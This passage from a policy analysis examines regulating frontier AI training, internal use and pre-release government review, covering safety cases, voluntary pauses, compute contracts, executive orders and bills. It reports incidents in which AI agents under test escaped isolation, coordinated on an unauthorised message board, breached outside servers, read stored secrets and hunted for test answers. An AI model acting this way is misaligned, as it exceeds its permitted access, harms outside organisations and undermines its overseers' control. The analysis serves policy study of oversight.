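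OpenAI's leaders have proposed thresholds based mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). If a model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes next, its perplexity over N tokens is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity means better prediction.

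The measure suits checks during training because developers can calculate it at any point and roughly forecast it from the planned computation. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code. An authority could reduce that problem by testing every model on the same secret text, but it would still need other tests for reasoning. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

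Some lawmakers think conditional criteria are too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. The ban would still need a test usable before or during training, so it would face the same measurement problem.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI made a more detailed proposal on 28 September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be compulsory before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. The proposal is based on safety cases, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes as reports in which a developer argues, step by step and with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI calls full safety cases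 "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The model's behaviour changes throughout training, so much of the developer's argument that training is safe has to concern the model's surroundings. The developer has to give reasons to believe that even a badly behaved model couldn't escape and that staff would notice if it tried. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes safeguards of this kind, including OpenAI attacking its own barriers to test them, continuous monitoring and records that nobody can alter. OpenAI also wants to correct flawed training tasks so that models don't earn rewards for cheating. OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the first training run.

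*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes OpenAI's procedure. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the team responsible for the run must respond. Senior research and safety leaders and the chief scientist then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers an urgent alert in time. If staff discover something that might invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

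The veto and the dissenting report should make it harder for a single manager to push a run through. But the reviewers all work for a company that benefits from continuing. Auditors would have access to check the argument, though OpenAI did not propose giving any public authority a veto. A legislature could require the same documents and let an outside regulator stop the run if the argument failed. The regulator would need staff who could spot a weak argument within days, because an idle cluster is expensive.

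In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach by requiring a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live access to the internet. A regulator could adopt that condition fairly easily, since an inspector can test a network connection without knowing what the model can do.

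### The pauses of 2026 and Anthropic's dropped pledge

In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also held back its largest planned training run while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited an error in the system that looks up internet addresses and got limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家.

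These pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt frontier training and resume it later, so a developer could technically comply with a legal order to pause. But OpenAI itself decided which work to stop and when it was safe to restart, and no authority could have extended either pause.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. The third version, in February 2026, removed that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

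In August Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. OpenAI announced its own pause days later, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In November Anthropic postponed its next pre-training run anyway. The delay may have been sincere and useful, but the public could not have relied on it, because Anthropic had already dropped its promise to delay training.

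A simple game shows why a promise to pause is weakest when competitors are close. Suppose two developers each gain 3 if both delay training and 1 if neither does. If only one delays, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each developer does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both delayed. A penalty of 2 for continuing makes delaying the better choice in either case. If its rival delays, a developer gets 3 by delaying and 2 by continuing. If its rival continues, it gets 0 by delaying and −1 by continuing.

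The game's numbers are invented, and the real pauses suggest that a short delay harms a developer less than the game implies. But OpenAI describes a similar problem. According to InfoCom, the company says that its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. A public authority could assure each developer that the others faced the same rules by inspecting them all and penalising those that broke them.

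OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wants legislation that would prevent companies from training or deploying more capable systems unless they met corresponding safety standards (Gupta, *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*). Both companies would benefit from rules that slowed their competitors, so legislators shouldn't treat their support as proof that a particular rule is well designed.

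### Computing contracts and leverage

A developer that has promised to pay for computing power has a reason to keep using it. In September 2026 Reuters saw a confidential prospectus for Anthropic's public share offering. The Reuters report, carried by CNA as *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*, says the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on infrastructure over a decade. About 80 per cent of this could not be cancelled or had to be paid regardless of use.

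| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Can Anthropic get out of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $111.1 billion | No; it must pay any shortfall in its spending |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | No; similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and doesn't put it right |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | About $161.2 billion | Largely no |
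| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Largely yes, with 90 days' notice |

The commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom total about $414 billion. An updated prospectus put data-centre commitments at $895.4 billion through 2045, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, though that figure covers a much longer period.

If the $414 billion fell due evenly over ten years, Anthropic would owe about $800 million a week, or $4.8 billion over a six-week pause. Delaying one training run would cost less than that because the company can use the same chips to serve customers or do other research, and its current bills are lower. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* puts its computing and infrastructure expenses at $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026, or about $340 million a week.

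The contracts therefore make a long, general halt much more expensive than a delay to a single model. They did not rule out a short delay, since Anthropic postponed its pre-training run after signing them. But EPA once feared that companies would cite money already spent on a building to argue against being refused a permit, and a developer could cite its computing contracts in the same way.

An opinion article in Common Dreams, a progressive American news site, proposes a federal licence with a power to pause training "that no take-or-pay contract can override". A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay whether or not it uses the service. A developer ordered to pause would have to comply regardless of its contracts, but it might still have to pay its suppliers.

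A legislature could require new contracts to suspend payments during an official pause. Suppliers would then bear some of the risk and probably charge more for computing power. Contracts signed before such a law would be harder to change, which is a reason not to wait for detailed criteria before creating the power to stop training.

### Unknown hazards, harmless models and rivals abroad

A model's weights need protection even though, as critics of early conditions can fairly say, nobody knows the hazard before training. A thief saves at least the cost of training a similar model, so a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars justifies serious security even if the model proves harmless. Not knowing the hazard makes it harder to decide whether the developer should prepare for ordinary criminals or for a foreign intelligence service. The authority could set minimum security requirements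 at first and raise them if tests during training revealed a dangerous ability.

Early conditions also impose costs on developers whose models would never have hurt anyone. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the cost of the computation it monitors, which is the computation a model uses to produce output, though the figure varies widely. If that computation made up half the cost of a training run, monitoring would add about 10 per cent to the total. A large developer can afford this, and a compute threshold would exempt most small ones.

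Smith warns that complicated rules could entrench a few powerful companies. Approved data centres would reduce this risk by letting smaller developers rent secure computing power instead of building their own facilities. Delay is harder to justify for a harmless model, particularly one that would help doctors or scientists. For most training runs, notice and an inspection of the facility may therefore be enough, with training stopped only if a developer fails a check or ignores its own test plan.

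The objection about rivals abroad has had more influence in Washington. President Trump has argued for milder rules because of the risk that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei replies that the United States can regulate its developers and keep its lead if it blocks exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cuts off remote access to data centres and protects model weights. His argument depends on the export controls working, and those controls would also protect Anthropic from Chinese competitors.

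The article in Common Dreams argues that an international agreement would be better. It argues that governments could verify one because advanced chips come from a few factories and frontier training needs huge data centres, although developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites. China and the United States have so far agreed only to a channel for communicating about AI incidents, so a long mandatory pause in American training could let Chinese developers catch up.

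Competition with China is a much weaker argument against requiring developers to secure model weights. If China can copy an American model during training, faster progress in the United States also helps China. A country that wants to stay ahead therefore has a reason to require developers to have security in place before training starts.

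## Conditions on internal use before release

A check at release can't prevent harm that happens while a model is still inside the company. In 2026, models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems. California and the EU have rules that affect internal use, but neither requires official permission before it begins.

### Why a check at release may come too late

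Testing cars and toys before sale is early enough because the main danger is to the customer. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that a powerful model is different because it can harm people who never use it. Someone could steal its weights, or employees could misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. The model could also pursue goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers.

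Stix and colleagues add that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first, often with weaker safeguards than their products have. If a company uses a flawed model to build the next one, the flaw could pass to the new model before any outsider has examined either one. Faster research would also widen the gap between what the company can do and what officials know it can do, which could leave a few people with a great deal of unsupervised power.

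METR still considers tests before release probably necessary, because they can prevent misuse by outsiders. It wants developers to forecast a model's abilities, test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, and monitor that use. It points out that a company can end the dangers of internal use by stopping it, but a thief can steal a model's weights even when nobody is using it. Conditions on internal use therefore can't replace security during training.

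The argument for conditions on internal use depends on internal models being capable and having access to important systems, and both were true in 2026. In August, Anthropic revealed that it had a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). Kwon and Casper explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that developers can let internal models read private code, change experimental code and start training runs, which outside customers' chatbots cannot do.

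The effect on research speed is less clear. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report says AI has made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

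Both figures could be right if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose a project takes 12 weeks without AI, and AI does half of it four times as fast. The project then takes 1.5 + 6 = 7.5 weeks, so it is only 1.6 times as fast overall. Both figures come from the company itself. They justify telling officials how developers use AI in research, but they don't show that research has sped up beyond anyone's control.

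### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. One of them was mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI was testing the model's cyberattack abilities with reduced safeguards. Copies of the model, working as autonomous agents, gained internet access without permission and searched other companies' systems for the answers to the test. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had placed in separate test environments, used an unauthorised message board.

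The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also read 956 stored secrets, including login credentials, in OpenAI's own systems. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but they decided not to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

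OpenAI then isolated its test environments more strictly, restricted internet access and tightened control of model weights. It now monitors models' written reasoning when they use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. This applies to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best released model at the time of the attack. The company has also set clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

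A release check would never have applied to this model. A check before internal use might also have missed the danger, since a legislature could easily exempt testing from its definition of use. OpenAI ran the test partly to decide what safeguards its models would need at release. A law that required more tests before release without controlling how developers ran them could therefore make such incidents more common.

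A requirement to isolate and monitor capable models during training and testing would have applied to the agents that breached Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitors using lessons from the incident. A duty to stop after any unauthorised internet access could have taken effect much sooner, since the agents first got online on 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. But the duty would need a clear reporting line, because the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how the agents were communicating.

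### Anthropic, a government test and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a setup mistake at an outside testing company had left a connection open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems.

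Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but a developer that runs so many tests should expect even a rare failure to happen several times. One of the three models involved, an unreleased research model, stopped after concluding that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, continued despite recognising that it had reached a real company. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases.

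The earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began its review, and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside testing companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that it also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, and it added tests for such behaviour.

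Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what happened, so a release check on the finished product with those safeguards on might have found nothing wrong. A more useful condition would require someone to confirm, before testing starts, that a supposedly offline system is offline. It would also have to cover outside testing companies, because one of them ran the environment in this case.

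A government examiner can cause the same kind of problem. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some tests need a live connection to be realistic, but the tester could still monitor the model and limit which systems it can reach. An authority that reviews models before release should have to meet the same conditions as developers.

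Meta also disclosed that a model had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, Axios reports. Similar cases have now occurred at three developers, so the problem looks wider than one company's carelessness. The incidents show that an unreleased model can cause harm outside the company, and that the developer may not notice for months. None of them involved an outsider stealing weights or an employee misusing a model, so we can't use them to judge how likely either is.

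### What existing laws and bills cover

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly covers internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model used internally will evade human oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company.

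Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they propose, these developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law does not let officials forbid the internal use a company describes.

They also can't easily check the description. Kwon and Casper point out that the law requires summaries rather than the underlying test data and provides no independent way to verify them. The law doesn't define "extensively" either, so a company could gradually increase its use of a model without ever deciding that extensive use had begun.

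Quarterly reports are also slow compared with the events of 2026, when OpenAI's agents went from their first unauthorised internet access to the attack on Hugging Face in about half a quarter. SB 53 separately requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of these incidents, as the law defines them, involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The other category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face attack qualified.

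*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), defends California's approach as a way to gather evidence without committing too early to rules that may not work. That is a reasonable answer to Collingridge's dilemma, provided the evidence is reliable. The report itself says California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

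New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes nearly the same duties on internal use. It also requires large developers to register with the state and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Officials learn from registration which companies to watch, but not which models those companies are using.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models generally begin when a developer places a model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU. A research model that never leaves the company may therefore fall outside them. Kwon and Casper suggest that many such models could still be covered, because Recital 97 treats a model as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service, even for its own use.

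The same recital, however, excludes models used purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could claim this exclusion for a model that only does research. The Commission could reply that the research is essential to the developer's next product. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but don't create duties, so the Act would be clearer if its articles specified whether the exclusion covers such models.

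The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, goes further. Signatories agree to assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, and to report serious incidents even if they never release the model. But they only have to send the Commission a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. That report must describe how they have used the model, including to develop other models, so the Commission may not learn the details of internal use until after it has happened.

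The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Energy Department their code, training data and weights on request. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying noncompliant models wouldn't cover models used only internally. Kwon and Casper add that officials would need to know an internal model existed before they could ask for it.

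After the incidents of 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 19 other organisations asked the Senate to require more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that by December, members of Congress were considering continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a required "kill switch". They had not agreed which to include in a final law.

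### Can a government define and observe internal use?

Developers test, use and improve a model at the same time. An engineer who asks an unfinished model to correct some code gets useful work from it and also learns how well it performs. A law that covered every such request would slow ordinary research, but if it exempted all research, a company could label almost anything it did as research.

Officials could define internal use by what the model does. Charnock and colleagues would cover models that do "privileged tasks", such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining important infrastructure, even if customers can also use them. Kwon and Casper suggest asking whether the company relies on a model's work, gives it access to sensitive systems or runs it with reduced safeguards. OpenAI was running the model behind the Hugging Face attack with reduced safeguards, so that model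 would have met the last test. Officials could instead set a limit on the total computation used to run a model. This would be easier to check, but a harmless model in heavy use could exceed the limit while a dangerous one in light use stayed below it.

Internal use is also harder to observe than a release. When a company releases a product, customers and outside researchers can report its faults, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model in use. SB 53 helps by protecting whistleblowers among employees responsible for dealing with critical safety risks, but employees can't report something nobody has noticed. In July, the organisations that Anthropic was able to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions, nor had Anthropic until it examined its records. Developers should therefore have to keep complete records and search them regularly.

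### Testing can't wait for permission

Developers change internal models too often for an authority to approve each version, let alone each test. Waiting for approval could also make the company less safe if it delayed the discovery of a dangerous ability. A law also couldn't simply require every test to use the safeguards of a finished product. OpenAI found that its usual ChatGPT setup reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100, but testers sometimes need to know what a model can do without that protection.

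An authority could instead set standing conditions for the test environment. It could inspect the isolation, monitoring and shutdown systems, then let the developer run as many tests as it liked there. The developer would need new permission only to connect the model to the internet, give it access to important company systems or reduce the monitoring. This approach resembles the EU's rules for contained work with genetically modified micro-organisms.

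Gradual change would still be a problem. Suppose a developer updates a model 20 times and each update raises its success rate on a cyberattack test by two percentage points. No single update looks important, but together they raise the rate by 40 points. The developer should therefore compare each version with the last one that officials reviewed, rather than with the previous version.

### Trade secrets and evaluators inside companies

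Reports on internal use can reveal sensitive information. If a company disclosed how much of its computing power went to internal models, competitors might learn about an unannounced training run or feel pressure to speed up their own research. Details of a monitoring system could help an attacker, or a model, evade it. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can manage most of these risks by publishing only summaries, delaying the release of sensitive facts and giving the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that a company could still be embarrassed if a regulator dislikes what it reads, but that is a poor reason to withhold the information from the regulator.

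Outside evaluators can also work inside the company, where they can examine sensitive material without taking it away. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to accept such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. OpenAI could redact their report, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions the report mentions. The Decoder reports that, according to METR, a full investigation of an incident, including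 its causes in training, could however take weeks or months. Evaluators who already worked at the company would know its systems and could start sooner.

But a voluntary evaluator depends on the company for access, and ARI warns in its letter that voluntary commitments extend only as far as companies allow. The American nuclear regulator, by contrast, places its own inspectors at power plants. A law could similarly give embedded AI evaluators the right to enter a company, see its records of internal tests and report directly to a public authority. To make their findings binding, the law would also have to let that authority stop a test or restrict a model's access. Evaluators could still become too close to the company, so the authority should appoint them, pay them from a fee charged to all large developers and move them regularly between companies.

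## Review before release

In a pre-release review, a government or an outside body examines a finished model before the developer offers it to customers. If the developer plans to publish the weights, the review is the last chance to prevent harm, since nobody can recall the weights once they are public. As of early December 2026, no American law required developers to wait for such a review. The Trump administration was running a voluntary one, and members of Congress had proposed several compulsory versions.

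### How a review works

A legislature has to decide which models need a review. Because compute thresholds are a poor guide to danger, De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would use one only to select models for closer examination, and judge those models by tests for dangerous abilities. She wants the threshold to be public. Export controls have worked this way for decades, with governments publishing limits on things like encryption key length but keeping their assessment methods secret.

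Reviewers also need access to the helpful-only version of the model. If they can use only the finished product and it refuses to help with a cyberattack, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the request. They can learn more from the model's written reasoning and the developer's training records, for example whether the model had already practised on the test questions.

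When a review period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If a 30-day review begins when the developer hands over the model, the developer could send important documents on day 25. If it begins only when officials declare the application complete, they could delay the start for months. A law could give officials a few days to list what is missing and start the review period once the developer has supplied it.

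De Mooy proposes a fixed set of outcomes for the review: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. If the deciding authority misses its deadline, the law can either treat the model as approved or make the developer keep waiting.

### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

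President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 sets up a review without any power to enforce it.

Section 3(a) directs officials to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies. Because only cyber abilities count, a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order.

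Under Section 3(b), developers can choose to ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", and to work with the government to select those partners. The 30 days are counted back from this limited release, so the general public might not get the model until much later.

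Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This is narrower than the ban on mandatory licensing described in press reports, because section 5 preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its export powers to force Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market.

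The order doesn't specify when the 30 days begin, whether officials can ask for more time, or what they should decide at the end. Since the developer needs no permission, nothing has to happen on day 30. The order also doesn't give developers any legally enforceable right, so a developer couldn't sue for a faster review.

A voluntary review also does not cover developers that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the criteria might be too narrow and the review too short to identify the risks. It warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract attackers.

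Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May but pulled out hours beforehand. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* reproduces that draft, which allowed up to 90 days of access and already denied the government licensing power. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, reportedly told him that reviews could slow American companies, help China and one day become compulsory. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged him to sign.

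Some industry officials wanted the period cut to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey, one of its managing directors, called the final figure of 30 days a minor win for the industry and thought the order was otherwise substantially the same.

### A framework that the public can't read

Officials finished the detailed framework by its August deadline but didn't publish it. The cyber test and the threshold are classified, but the order does not classify the framework itself (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

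The government and companies also don't have to publish a review's findings, or even say that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A hospital choosing between two models can't find out whether officials examined either. De Mooy would keep particular technical findings classified but publish yearly figures on how many models officials reviewed, how long they took and what they decided.

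### The request to limit GPT-5.6

The government influenced one release before the framework was ready. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios called it the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Its source said officials had stepped in because the model had abilities like those of Claude Mythos. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

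OpenAI agreed and launched a limited preview the next day for about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved these companies. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation. By then, OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month.

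The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did more testing during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release.

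### Did the voluntary scheme become a licence?

Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government in effect already has a standing veto over releases.

The White House official was right about the order's legal effect. OpenAI faced no penalty under the order and could have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. But the Commerce Department had stopped Anthropic's models two weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably fear the same treatment. De Mooy thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would do them more harm than complying.

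There is also evidence that the episode was not simple coercion. OpenAI began working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic, and it may have wanted officials' advice or goodwill anyway. However, Altman told employees that a government-limited launch was not the company's preferred long-term model, which suggests that OpenAI would have chosen a wider release if left alone.

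The request therefore worked like a temporary licence for one model, because a separate legal power made it risky to refuse. This single case is weak evidence of a general licensing system. OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive", but the secrecy makes it impossible to know whether officials asked for changes. The evidence would be much stronger if the government punished a developer for releasing a covered model against its wishes.

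If this is licensing, it lacks the protections a licensing law normally provides. OpenAI had no published standard to meet, no fixed date for an answer and no way to appeal. The public had no assurance either, since officials could drop their objections without giving reasons.

### What the laws and bills would require

The American AI Security Act would make the voluntary review compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. They would also have to hand over information about training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

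The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with one possible 30-day extension. The developer could generally release the model only if it carried out the agency's recommendations. If the government didn't finish the review in time, the developer could release the model without it.

Senate negotiators have discussed a broader duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that the commerce secretary might also be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. These details came from Senate aides and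 other people close to the talks because the negotiators had not published a text. They were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

Anthropic's draft bill would make a release much harder to stop. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the power to do so would cover only foreseeable, near-term disasters that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The cause would have to be a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that its developer could no longer control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it.

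The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, relies on private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide, before each release, whether the model was safe enough. If an auditor reported no imminent risk, that would therefore not mean it had approved the release.

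The laws passed so far mainly require developers to publish information. Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it releases the model. The report covers the model's intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and describe how far outside evaluators took part. The developer can publish all this on release day, which leaves officials no time to act on it first. The duty normally applies to limited releases too, unless outsiders receive the model mainly to evaluate it or help develop it.

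New York came closer to imposing a condition on release. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments replaced that ban with duties modelled on California's.

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to send the Commission a report on their risk assessment and safeguards by the time they place a model on the market. In some cases they can send an interim version first and finish the report within 15 working days. The Commission can use the report to enforce the AI Act, but signatories don't have to wait for its approval.

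| Measure | Before release | Power to stop a release | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14409 | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before limited release | None under the order | In effect |
| American AI Security Act | Compulsory NSA review of 30 days, plus 30 if extended | Developer must generally follow NSA recommendations, unless the review is late | In House committees |
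| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits and risk plans | Emergency order against an imminent catastrophic risk | In a House committee; a sponsor is rewriting it |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Proof of reasonable steps, if officials ask | Government can block certain models; company can sue | Under discussion, not introduced |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Tests, public reports and outside evaluation | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |
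| SB 53 | Public report, at the latest on release day | None; the state can seek penalties for breaches | In force |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | None; the state can seek penalties for breaches | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Model report to the Commission | No approval needed; the AI Act applies separately | Applies to signatories |

The American bills may change a good deal. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan may put forward a revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author. Democrats will control both houses, but AP found no agreement among lawmakers on whether federal rules should override state ones. Any bill would also need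 either Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.

### Release by default when time runs out

Under deemed approval, an agency without enough staff will let models through unexamined. Suppose an agency can examine two models at once and each review takes 30 days, so it can finish about 24 a year. If developers submit 36, because modified versions count too, a third will reach the market without a completed review. If every review takes the full 60 days, the agency can finish only 12, and that share rises to two thirds.

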